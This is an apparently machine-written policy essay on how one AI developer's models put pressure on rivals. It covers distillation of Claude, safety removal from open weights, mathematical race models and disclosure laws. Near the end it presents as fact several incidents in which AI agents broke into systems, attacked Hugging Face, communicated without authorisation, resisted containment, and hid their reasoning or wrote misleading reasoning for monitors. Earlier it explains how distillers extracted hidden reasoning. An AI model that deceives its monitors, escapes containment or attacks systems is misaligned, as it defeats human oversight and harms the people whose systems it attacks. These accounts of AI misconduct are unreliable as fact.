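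Hiding the model's reasoning makes its answers less useful for training. Claude now returns a summary and a coded reference that lets the system retrieve the full reasoning later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by copying the reference into a new session and prompting Claude to turn it back into text. Another developer tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the messages that come before the reasoning, a common way to extract it. These measures also make it harder for honest users to learn why an answer went wrong, and for outside researchers to look for signs of misalignment in the model's reasoning.

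The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. This works only if the recipient doesn't know about it. If the company flags a customer by mistake, that customer could unknowingly rely on a worse answer, which seems harder to justify than an outright block.

Regional bans have had mixed results. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. But ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that a House committee found Chinese users kept their access to American models through proxies and resellers after the models' developers tightened their controls. The ban also created a market for resellers, some of which record their customers' conversations and sell them to AI developers. These purchased conversations may come from ordinary users with no intention of training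 anything, and Martindale regards them as harder to stop than direct attacks.

The defences do seem to affect which model a distiller chooses. Zhipu first tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, gave up because of its stronger safeguards, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. Anthropic has seen no attempts against its invitation-only Mythos models. Limiting access therefore appears to work best, but it denies the model to nearly every legitimate customer. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, concludes that companies' own defences are necessary but not enough, and calls for government help. Sharing information about attackers between companies is the most promising part of this, because otherwise a distiller blocked by one company can move to the next.

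### Who is entitled to complain

Critics find it hypocritical for AI companies to object when others train on their models' output, since the companies themselves trained on huge amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. Fortune (2026) discussed Anthropic's February accusations alongside the company's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, who alleged that it had downloaded books in bulk from pirate libraries. American and Chinese developers also borrow from each other. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes American developers building products on Chinese open models.

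The usual reply is that distillation is fine with permission, and that the problem is fake identities, stolen payment cards and broken contracts. In *The Distillation Panic* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, accepts part of this but objects to the term "distillation attacks" because it lumps a standard training method together with abuse of an API. He worries that the confusion is contributing to proposals that would hurt American companies building on Chinese models.

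The reply distinguishes Moonshot's conduct from that of American companies that download openly published weights. It does much less to distinguish Moonshot's conduct from downloading pirated books, whose authors hadn't given permission either. Anthropic's complaint about fairness is therefore weak, but the safety argument doesn't depend on fairness. If distillation gives someone a model that can help with a biological weapon and lacks the original's safeguards, the danger is the same whether or not the original developer paid for its books.

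### Published weights

Some developers, including several of the Chinese companies above, publish their models' weights for anyone to download. They can't undo this, because deleting the original file doesn't delete the copies people have downloaded. They also can't see or block misuse of those copies, just as they couldn't if the weights had been stolen.

Retraining an open model to stop refusing harmful requests is cheap. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with a single chip and less than $200. The retrained model refused about 1% of the harmful requests in their tests. A developer therefore has to judge an open model by what it could do after someone has tried to make it dangerous.

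Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous they could become. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it at biology and hacking, with web browsing for the biology tasks. The trained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's High threshold in both areas. Compared with other open models, it may have added slightly to what people could do in biology. This was good evidence for releasing gpt-oss at the time. But people can combine the same weights with later training methods and better tools, and OpenAI can't undo the release if one of these makes a big difference.

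Another approach is to leave the dangerous knowledge out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on this material, and they were not noticeably worse at unrelated tasks. But they could still use the information when someone put it in the prompt, so filtering doesn't help much against an attacker who can search for documents. Filtering may also be less effective in much larger models, which can work out more for themselves, and it makes a model less useful to legitimate biologists.

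Open models already reach users whom their developers might have refused. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* cites a February 2026 analysis by CSIS, an American think tank, which found that Russian military developers were adapting Qwen, DeepSeek and other Chinese models for use in Ukraine. The developers run the models on isolated networks to process intelligence and analyse reconnaissance. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* finds that Chinese models built partly through distillation are used in military and public security work. These uses fall well short of an extreme catastrophe, but they show that an American company's ban on military customers may not keep its model's abilities from military users.

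Developers can also train new models on the outputs of a published model. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, so developers have less need for Claude or GPT. Anthropic's account checks don't prevent this kind of distillation. If a distilled model reaches a dangerous level of capability and its developer publishes the weights, anyone can build on it.

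Developers still have good reasons to publish weights. Researchers outside the big companies can inspect a model's internal activity, modify the model and repeat each other's experiments, including those on safety. A hospital can run the model without sending patient records to anyone, and a small company can build a product without depending on a supplier that might raise its prices or withdraw the model. People defending computer systems get a tool that nobody can switch off. Openness also supports Magma's aim of preventing takeover by people, since a small group has less power over everyone else if others have comparable AI.

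Some of these benefits don't require the most capable model. Safety researchers and many businesses can learn a lot from one that is a year old. An older model is a weaker answer to the argument about power, because a government with a much better closed model might still dominate people with an old open one. For most abilities, a sensible compromise is to delay publication, test a copy of the model that has been deliberately trained to do harm, and publish the model only if that copy adds little to the danger from existing open models. The delay gives defenders time to patch software and the developer time to discover what the model can do. The case for openness is much weaker for a model that could substantially help someone cause a pandemic, because even widespread access to the same model might not produce a defence in time.

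### A rival's research assistant

An ordinary paying customer can also use a model to build a competing one, even without training on its answers. The model might find a bug in the training code, design an experiment or help a small team do the work of a larger one.

In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, Clymer expects this kind of help to become the main new risk once AI triples the speed of AI software research, and calls that risk "very non-trivial" but probably not very high compared with what comes later. Clymer suggests that overall AI progress would then be only 1.5 times as fast. The two figures are consistent if half the work goes three times as fast and the other half, such as obtaining more chips, doesn't speed up. A year of progress would then take eight months, two for the faster half and six for the rest.

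If a careless rival is a year from building a model that could cause an extreme catastrophe, and help from the developer's model cuts that to eight months, everyone has four months less to prepare. Safety researchers can use the same help, though. Clymer notes that eight months of safety research at ten times the usual speed would amount to more than six years of work. Whether selling the model makes the world safer therefore depends on who uses it and whether it speeds up safety work as much as everything else.

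Epoch AI stresses that a shared improvement won't close the gap between two companies if it helps both equally. That is true for the question of who wins, but it offers little reassurance on Clymer's question, because both companies can reach dangerous models sooner even if the gap stays the same.

Some of this assistance is already happening. Anthropic found that Alibaba had used Claude to develop its reinforcement learning environments and its internal infrastructure for building models, and for research on model architecture. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. These examples show that a rival can combine distillation with ordinary engineering help, but not how much time either company saved.

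A developer could ban such uses, but the ban would be hard to enforce because a student fixing a training program for a university project may ask the same question as an engineer at a large competitor. Checking who the customer is would help more than checking the question, though a competitor could get around this by using a reseller. A stronger measure is to keep the model internal, as Anthropic did with Model 2. The company then gives up revenue, which in Magma's case would fund more safety work, and outside safety researchers lose the model's help.

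### Published papers and people who change jobs

It is hard to decide what to keep secret. Google researchers published the 2015 paper that introduced distillation under that name, and other companies now use a method derived from it against Google. When the paper came out, nobody could have known which of that year's ideas would matter in a contest between governments a decade later.

Methods also spread when people change jobs, and Toner notes that some of these moves are between countries. A developer can ask employees to sign confidentiality agreements, but they will still remember which approach worked. California, where several of the largest developers are based, also voids most agreements not to join a competitor. Telling fewer employees about each method would reduce leaks, but it would also slow research and could leave the safety team without information it needs to judge a new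 model.

Partial publication is more practical. Clymer wants Magma to share its safety research with other developers, and a company can publish a way to detect deception without publishing its training recipe. Toner lists other information that would help governments and the public while giving away few trade secrets, including the results of dangerous-capability tests, the goals a company trains its models to pursue, why it considers its precautions adequate, and how far it has automated its own research.

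The difficult cases are methods that help with both safety and capability. For example, a better way to check an AI's work can help researchers catch sabotage, but it can also provide a better signal for training a more capable model. The company could first share such a method privately with other developers' safety teams and outside reviewers, then publish it some months later. It would get less independent criticism this way, and the method might still leak. If a method mainly makes models safer, these drawbacks are usually a reason to publish it promptly, since rivals can't make their own models safer with a method that only one company knows.

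## How a model's existence and use put pressure on rivals

A rival can react to a model because it learns what the model can do or loses customers to it, even without access to the model's weights, answers or underlying methods. Clymer names both as causes of competition risk. A developer can choose how widely to deploy a model, but it can't easily take back what rivals have already heard about it.

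### Learning that something is possible

A competitor's success can make research seem worth funding when it previously looked too risky. Suppose a company could spend $1 billion on a new way of training models. Success would be worth $3 billion, but its researchers give the idea only a 20% chance of working. The expected return is $600 million, so the company doesn't try. Then a competitor announces a model that clearly uses something similar. If this raises the researchers' estimate to 80%, the expected return becomes $2.4 billion and the project goes ahead, even though the competitor hasn't explained its method.

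OpenAI's o1 may have put pressure on DeepSeek. OpenAI announced the model in September 2024 with charts showing that scores rose with more reinforcement learning and more thinking time, but OpenAI hid the model's reasoning and gave few details of the method. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later. It had already published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics, so it probably didn't get the idea from OpenAI. But the charts were good evidence that the idea was worth much more computing power.

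Deploying a model puts pressure on rivals by costing them money. Suppose a company needs six weeks to test its new model for dangerous abilities. If no comparable product exists, most customers will wait, and the delay costs little. But if a competitor's model is already on sale and the company is losing $50 million in sales a week, the delay costs $300 million. The competitor also has more revenue to spend on chips and researchers, and a stronger case to make to investors.

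Keeping a model internal removes most of this commercial pressure, but rivals who know about the model can still worry, as with Anthropic's Model 2. Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on an index of general capability, or about a month of progress, but suspects that this understates the difference. For a company that expects AI to speed up AI research, news that Anthropic's researchers had a better assistant than anyone could buy might be more alarming than a product launch.

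### Anthropic's account of its own effect

Anthropic discusses this problem in its February risk report, under the heading "Acceleration dynamics". Apart from distillation and leaks, Anthropic thinks it may speed up other developers by showing that AI can make money, which attracts investment to the whole field, and by reserving computing power. Reserving chips leaves fewer for everyone else in the short run, but large orders also lead suppliers to expand, and competitors can buy from the larger supply later.

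All of this makes it easier for others to build powerful AI. Anthropic's list leaves out the central competition risk, that a rival will drop its precautions because it is afraid of falling behind. Mowshowitz says the August version of the section is similar. He adds the missing point, that people push much harder when they are behind, and thinks this is clearly having a large effect on OpenAI.

Anthropic doesn't know whether acceleration makes the world more or less dangerous. Acceleration leaves researchers less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous. It also leaves fewer rounds in which to improve safety measures, and gives governments less time to regulate. But Anthropic suggests that moving fast may preserve the lead that democracies have over authoritarian states. Very advanced AI would also be more likely to arrive before chips are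 extremely plentiful and while training methods resemble today's. The company thinks today's methods tend to avoid the kind of training most likely to produce dangerous goals.

Two of these benefits are hard to reconcile with the ways Anthropic thinks it accelerates others. Distillation helps Chinese developers follow American ones, so it narrows the lead that speed is supposed to preserve. Reserving computing power leads to more chips, but the hoped-for benefit depends on there being fewer. The argument about training methods doesn't have this problem, but it is less convincing after the hacking incidents of 2026, to which ordinary training probably contributed.

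Anthropic calls acceleration a "difficult-to-analyze caveat" to its conclusion that its risks are low, and still judges that its work benefits society overall. Acceleration is hard to analyse, but it could easily be a careful developer's largest effect on the risk of catastrophe, since the developer's own models may be safer than the rival models whose development it speeds up. If so, acceleration should be included in the main risk calculation.

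### How a close rival limits the leader's precautions

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c + (1 − s) wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

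Armstrong and colleagues assign a successful AI a value of 1 for the team that builds it and 1 − e for every other team, while a disaster has a value of 0 for everyone. They call e "enmity", and it measures how much a team minds a rival winning. At e = 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with a gap of g between them. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − g, so its chance of building a successful AI is just under s − g. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect a payoff of s(1 − e). It will therefore try to overtake when

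s − g > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > g ÷ e.

The leader can't take more precautions than g ÷ e without giving the follower a reason to overtake. The leader has no reason to take fewer, because that would only make its AI more dangerous. So it chooses g ÷ e, or complete safety if g ÷ e is 1 or more.

| Gap between the teams | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
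| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

In the top row, if the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win with a level just under 0.2. That would give the follower only about a 20% chance of success, but at e = 1 it gets nothing if the leader succeeds, so it would take the chance. The leader therefore has to go down to 0.3, where the follower could not win even with no precautions. If e is 0.5, the follower gets something from the leader's success, so the leader can be more careful. A larger lead also allows the leader more safety, because the follower would have to give up more of its own to overtake.

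In this model, the most dangerous release is therefore one that brings a follower almost level with the leader, while a release that puts the leader further ahead makes the world safer. The second result deserves suspicion, partly because it is convenient for whoever is leading. The model also assumes that teams can't change their capability, whereas a real company that sees the gap widening can buy more chips, hire more people or start copying.

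### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams may be safer when they know less. They suppose that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these results:

- If neither team knows any capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 0%.
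- If each team knows only its own, the chance is 33%.
- If both teams know both, it is 42%.

The first figure is easy to check. Suppose both teams plan complete safety, and one considers cutting its level by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by 0.01 ÷ 2, or 0.005. But it already had a 50% chance of winning, and in those cases the cut adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel, so it has no reason to cut. If it knew that the other team was barely ahead, it would be tempted, because the same cut would decide the race.

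Knowing how rivals compare can also reduce competition. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds that rivals who discover they are far apart may compete less, though those who discover they are close may cut corners on safety. The paper also finds that races are usually at least as dangerous, and often more so, when a small lead in performance gives a bigger advantage.

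AI companies today are closest to the case where everyone knows everything, because they publish their scores on the same tests and outsiders rank them within days. That doesn't mean they should keep their results secret. A company can't avoid knowing its own capability, so secrecy could at most lower the figure in the example from 42% to 33%. Armstrong and colleagues find that secrecy can make things worse when enmity is low and capability matters little. It would also keep regulators and the public from learning what the models can do.

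### The most reckless competitor

In that model, only the winner's precautions matter. That suits a race with one winner, but several companies now sell powerful AI models at once, and any of them could cause a catastrophe. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) considers this situation. Each developer decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more useful and win the developer more of the market, but if any developer loosens them past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers the catastrophe.

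In every stable outcome that Polborn considers, all developers are equally loose. A developer that is stricter than the loosest one loses business without making anyone safer, since the danger depends on the loosest. How loose they all are depends only on the developer that wants the prize most, even though the others may be much more cautious by nature.

Polborn gives a formula for a simple version in which risk rises steadily with looseness. N is the number of developers. π is the value of winning to the most eager one, where avoiding catastrophe is worth 1. α measures how decisive a small advantage is. With α = 3, the looser of two developers wins 57% of the time if it is 10% looser, and with α = 30 it wins 95% of the time. The safest stable outcome has

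chance of catastrophe = 1 ÷ [1 + N²/(N − 1) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)]

Suppose the prize is worth only a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe, so π = 0.1.

| Developers | Catastrophe if α = 3 | Catastrophe if α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

Each of the two developers accepts the 41.7% risk for an even chance at a prize worth 0.1, which is a very poor trade-off. A developer with no rivals would take no risk in this model, because looseness is useful only for winning.

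Polborn's model suggests that a release can do harm if it leads the most eager rival to believe that the prize is bigger or that a small advantage will decide who wins, and that reassuring the cautious rivals does not help. A developer might therefore care less about the industry's average reaction than about the reactions of one or two particular companies.

The two models differ on whether more competitors increase the risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams mean that the leader is more likely to have someone close behind. With known capabilities, μ = 1 and e = 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five. In Polborn's model, the developers start out equal, and adding more makes it less likely that a little more recklessness will win. If a company deciding whether to enter would be close to the leader in a race that only one can win, Armstrong's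 model is probably the better guide, and the company's entry increases the risk.

### Models in which the race stops

Ord argues in an unpublished paper, *AI races*, that companies are unlikely to end up with very low levels of safety because they all have better options, such as choosing at random who drops out or enforcing an agreement to publish safety research.

Armstrong's numbers illustrate why dropping out can be attractive. With a gap of 0.3 and e = 0.5, racing gives the leader an expected payoff of 0.6 and the follower 0.3. If the follower drops out, the leader can take every precaution, which raises the leader's payoff to 1 and the follower's to 0.5. But once the leader has slowed down, the follower could secretly start again, win with a safety level just under 0.7 and do better still. The bargain therefore works only if the leader can tell whether the follower has stopped. It also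 fails at e = 1, where the follower gains nothing by dropping out.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of a race comes from wanting to win. In its model, three companies pass through a dangerous period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. When they race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, compared with 69 months and 4.1% under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit.

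The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan asks why companies would go that fast. At racing speed, another month of delay would reduce the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points. Impatience and counting only their own share of the damage explain less than a tenth of the companies' willingness to forgo that month. The rest has to come from the contest, because Gan adjusts its strength until the companies choose the assumed speed. The result therefore suggests that fear of losing could be the main reason if real companies are racing, but it doesn't show that they are.

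Gan's companies slow down without any rule if each one immediately publishes everything it learns about capabilities. None can then get ahead, so none gains by hurrying. Each company's research also advances all the others, so that company bears the full danger its research adds. Gan acknowledges that real publication comes late, leaves things out and reaches foreign rivals. A developer that tried this alone would also create a proliferation risk by giving its insights to competitors that gave nothing back.

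The risk of disaster can also be enough to end a race. Gan describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms approach a safety threshold that rises over time, and a disaster would hurt both. The firms race forever only if the risk is low. Slowing down is harder to sustain if they can hide their capabilities, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was safest. The results differ because a firm deciding whether to keep slowing down needs to see that the other is doing the same.

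### A race in the laboratory

These models assume that companies calculate carefully. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people actually behave. Participants played in pairs and chose between Safe and Unsafe development each round. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. But each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round.

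Players facing a maximum risk of 90% played no more safely than those facing 60%, and a separate test of their attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that cautious people would choose Unsafe less often.

The rival's behaviour was a better predictor. In the fullest analysis, which covered 338 people, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just done so. Being ahead made players more careful if both had played Safe in the previous round, which fits Armstrong's model. Being ahead had no such effect on players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves.

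Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so another experiment should confirm them before anyone relies on them. The effect of being ahead is especially fragile, because it is statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. The risk in the game also fell only on the player who took it, whereas a catastrophe would hurt everyone. Even so, the experiment gives some support to the worry that one company's visible haste encourages haste in another.

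### ChatGPT and DeepSeek R1

The best-documented reaction to a release is Google's response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI opened to the public on November 30, 2022. Three weeks later, The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". In January 2023 the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI, and to speed up its reviews of whether new products were fair and ethical. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February and opened it to the public in March. Bloomberg later reported that a senior manager had overruled staff who thought Bard was not ready.

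Google already knew that a chatbot like ChatGPT was possible. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design on which ChatGPT was based, and the company had presented a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021. After ChatGPT's release, however, the public was using a competitor's product. The episode is therefore good evidence that deployment can put pressure even on a rival that already knows how to build the model.

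Some of the pressure was deliberate. When Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", referring to Google. A normal company has commercial reasons to alarm its competitors, though one in Magma's position would want to avoid doing so.

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is a less clear case. Its weights were free to download, and it performed roughly as well as o1 on many tests. A week after the release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model impressive and wrote that his company would "pull up some releases", meaning bring them forward. OpenAI released o3-mini four days later. But it had announced in December that o3-mini would come out around the end of January, so the date alone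 doesn't show that R1 affected the timing.

Increased spending is similarly hard to attribute to R1. OpenAI and its partners announced a $500 billion data centre project one day after R1 came out, and Meta announced plans to spend $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025 four days after the release. Neither could have drawn up such plans in a few days, and Microsoft had announced $80 billion of spending before R1 came out. R1 may have made these companies more determined, but the spending boom had already begun.

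### Shorter safety tests

Less testing before release would be the most direct sign that competition is increasing risk. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources attributed the change to competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

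OpenAI's reply could be true but not very reassuring. Automated tests can run in hours and cover more questions than people can. But they check for problems that someone has already thought of, whereas people with several months can follow up a strange result. One GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities came to light only after two months of testing.

In an earlier example, OpenAI squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week in May 2024 to meet a launch date its leaders had already set, according to The Washington Post. The company launched the model the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that the timing had something to do with Google. But a company might also choose that date merely to get more attention than its rival.

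Competition can reduce ordinary care too. A commenter in *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* points out that even companies indifferent to catastrophe have reasons to delay a release, since they don't want to launch a broken or insecure product. The commenter thinks Anthropic's presence makes OpenAI somewhat more willing to skip the testing that prevents this. If so, a rival's haste could matter for extreme risks even if its leaders never believed in them, because testing for ordinary faults would have caught other faults too.

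### The models of 2026

Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) described a general weakening of safety measures in March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, blamed the companies. He told Axios that they had resisted binding rules for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

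Anthropic's models have been an obvious source of pressure since then. Mowshowitz's remark about OpenAI is a close observer's plausible reading of events, but it is not a documented case like Google's code red, because he doesn't name a release that OpenAI hurried or a test that it dropped. The incidents in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face show serious carelessness at a company under pressure. But Anthropic's tests had similar failures while Anthropic was arguably in the lead, so being behind can't be the whole explanation.

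Some evidence suggests that competitive pressure does not always speed up releases. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August because of the model's hacking ability, even though Anthropic already had Mythos 5 and had just disclosed Model 2. The incidents of that summer also led to more discussion of slowing down. Anthropic distinguishes between a company that puts safety before speed in its own decisions and processes that would protect the whole field from a race to the bottom. OpenAI's delay was an example of the first, and it shows that a company under pressure can still wait when the danger is specific and hard to deny.

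### How much one developer adds

Measuring competition risk properly requires knowing what rivals would have done if the model had never appeared. Several companies release models within weeks of each other, chips improve for all of them at once, and many share the same investors, so a burst of activity after a release may be unrelated to that release. Companies' own explanations may not reveal the real cause either, because a manager who wants to launch early can blame a competitor, and a company accused of cutting its tests has a reason to deny that competition was the cause.

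Changes to a developer's plans are better evidence of competitive pressure than the order of events. Google's presentation is valuable because it describes an existing review process and a decision to loosen it. Evidence that a developer moved a launch earlier after a rival's announcement, or dropped a planned test, would be similarly informative. Records of such changes are usually private, so outsiders mostly learn about them from leaks, which tend to reveal the worst cases.

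Even if rivals clearly react to a model, its developer may not have made a lasting difference. If another company would have released an equally impressive model four months later, the first developer brought the pressure forward by four months. That could matter a lot if those months fall just before AI can take over AI research, and very little otherwise. Clymer likewise thinks competition becomes more dangerous as capabilities improve, and expects that a company slowing down early would be unlikely to slow anyone else, because there is little political will to coordinate.

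Rivals may respond when Magma speeds up even if they don't respond when it slows down. Google loosened its reviews within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and it probably wouldn't have tightened them again just because OpenAI paused for a month. In Gan's model, rivals do respond to one company's restraint, but they only partly match it.

A single company's effect can also be small even when companies together create a large risk. In the version of Armstrong's model with five teams and an 83% chance of disaster, removing one team reduces the chance only to 80%, so each team could truthfully call its own contribution minor. Yet if only one team remained, it would take every precaution and the chance would be zero.

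## Ways to reduce the pressure on rivals

A developer can ease this pressure on its own by revealing less about its models or selling less access to them. But neither step does much about a rival's fear that it will lose if it is the only careful company. To reduce that fear, the developer needs to either make promises rivals can believe or reach an agreement with them.

### Saying less about a model

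A developer can release a model and still limit what rivals learn about which research is worth funding, by keeping some of its findings private. For example, OpenAI could have released o1 without its charts on reinforcement learning. Researchers elsewhere may have learned more from those charts than from the product.

Hiding a model completely is much harder. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis using an unreleased research version of Claude. Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for more than 150 years, so rivals could draw conclusions about the model without a product launch. Employees also talk, and more than two dozen sources contributed to Mills's article. To keep a strong model secret, a developer would have to stop using it for anything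 impressive in public. Rivals who had heard rumours might then assume the worst.

Secrecy meant to calm rivals would also deprive governments, researchers and the public of warnings. Outsiders learned from Anthropic's August risk report that its biological classifiers had not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months, which The Next Web considered the most serious finding in the report. Rivals themselves could miss dangerous faults in their own systems. Anthropic found Claude's break-ins only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its own records.

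People inside a company can also miss the importance of what they see. According to a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office, a team at OpenAI noticed models communicating without authorisation as early as late May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody escalated it. In the letter, the office also complains that Anthropic did not answer when asked whether anyone had noticed strange network traffic in its own tests before July 23, or whether anyone was responsible for reviewing the logs. Outsiders can't judge how well a company watches its models if it won't answer questions like these.

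Even published accounts need checking. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer. The error was small, but the survey was part of the evidence on how close AI was to automating the company's research.

Partial publication is a reasonable compromise here too. A company can report accidents and failed safeguards without revealing its training methods. Tests of dangerous abilities are harder to handle, because announcing that a model can break into well-defended networks warns people but also advertises the model. A developer could give those results to governments and outside evaluators first, then publish them some months later.

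A company can keep details of its work secret without anyone's agreement, but outsiders can't easily tell what it has left out. Keeping methods secret slows proliferation a little. But when a company keeps a model's behaviour secret, fewer people are looking for sabotage, which makes it harder to catch.

### What developers have to disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. They must also publish a report when they make a new frontier model available to others, but not for a model they keep in-house. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the public has no right to see these summaries. Developers must report critical safety incidents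 within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

The European Union's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Before putting a model on the European market, companies that sign the safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. They also report serious incidents. The law focuses on models on the market, so it is less clear how far it covers a model that a company uses only for its own research.

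In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI judge that Anthropic's risk reports contain broadly the information that SB 53 and the EU code require. Anthropic publishes the reports with redactions and promises one every three to six months. They must cover any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Since a policy update in July 2026, Anthropic has also had to disclose every redaction, at least in general terms. The same update reduced the number of employees guaranteed to see the full text, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200.

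A developer can therefore obey these laws while telling its rivals very little about an internal model. This is fairly close to the compromise of informing governments first. But California receives the company's summary of its own assessment, so officials learn about a danger only if the company has looked for it and described it fairly.

### Keeping the model inside the company

Withholding a model from customers removes most of the commercial pressure on rivals, though that need not be why a company does it.

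Anthropic told Axios that it kept Model 2 internal because it was one of the exploratory versions the company routinely trains without intending to release. Mowshowitz notes that the August report also describes a Model 1, broadly similar to Mythos 5, which Anthropic doesn't expect to deploy widely even among its own staff. Anthropic did not mention calming its rivals, so if keeping Model 2 internal did calm them, that was probably a side effect.

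It isn't clear that Model 2 reduced the pressure on rivals. Anthropic's staff used it heavily for coding, data generation and work by AI agents. One analyst told Axios that if the other companies slowed down and Anthropic didn't pause internally, Anthropic would probably be the first to reach AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can). A competitor could easily reach the same conclusion. If a company withholds a model that makes its research 1.5 times as fast, it makes nine months of progress in six months, but anyone judging it by its products sees none. Rivals who suspect this have a reason to hurry even though they haven't lost any customers.

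By November 2026, staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep all future frontier models internal, and whether to train new ones at all. Mills reports that they were worried about control, because the strongest unreleased models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain in internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version for the people monitoring them. One proposal was to keep the best models internal and sell narrower products built on them, such as products for science or business.

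OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said it had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to improve security. Neither company said it was trying to take pressure off the other.

Withholding a model prevents misuse by customers and distillation by competitors, but not theft or sabotage. Monitoring helps more with sabotage than withholding does, and after the hacking incidents Anthropic extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most of its internal use of AI agents. Keeping a model internal also gives a company's leaders an ability that nobody else has, which is a reason to worry about takeover by a small group.

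A company can withhold a model from sale without its rivals doing the same, if it can afford the lost revenue. Outsiders can check that the model isn't for sale, but not what the company does with it. Customers may also turn to a rival. When Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, the Defense Department cut its use of Claude, and Axios reported that hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks. A rival that gains such customers may feel less desperate, so the risk from competition could still fall, even though the amount of AI in use hardly changes.

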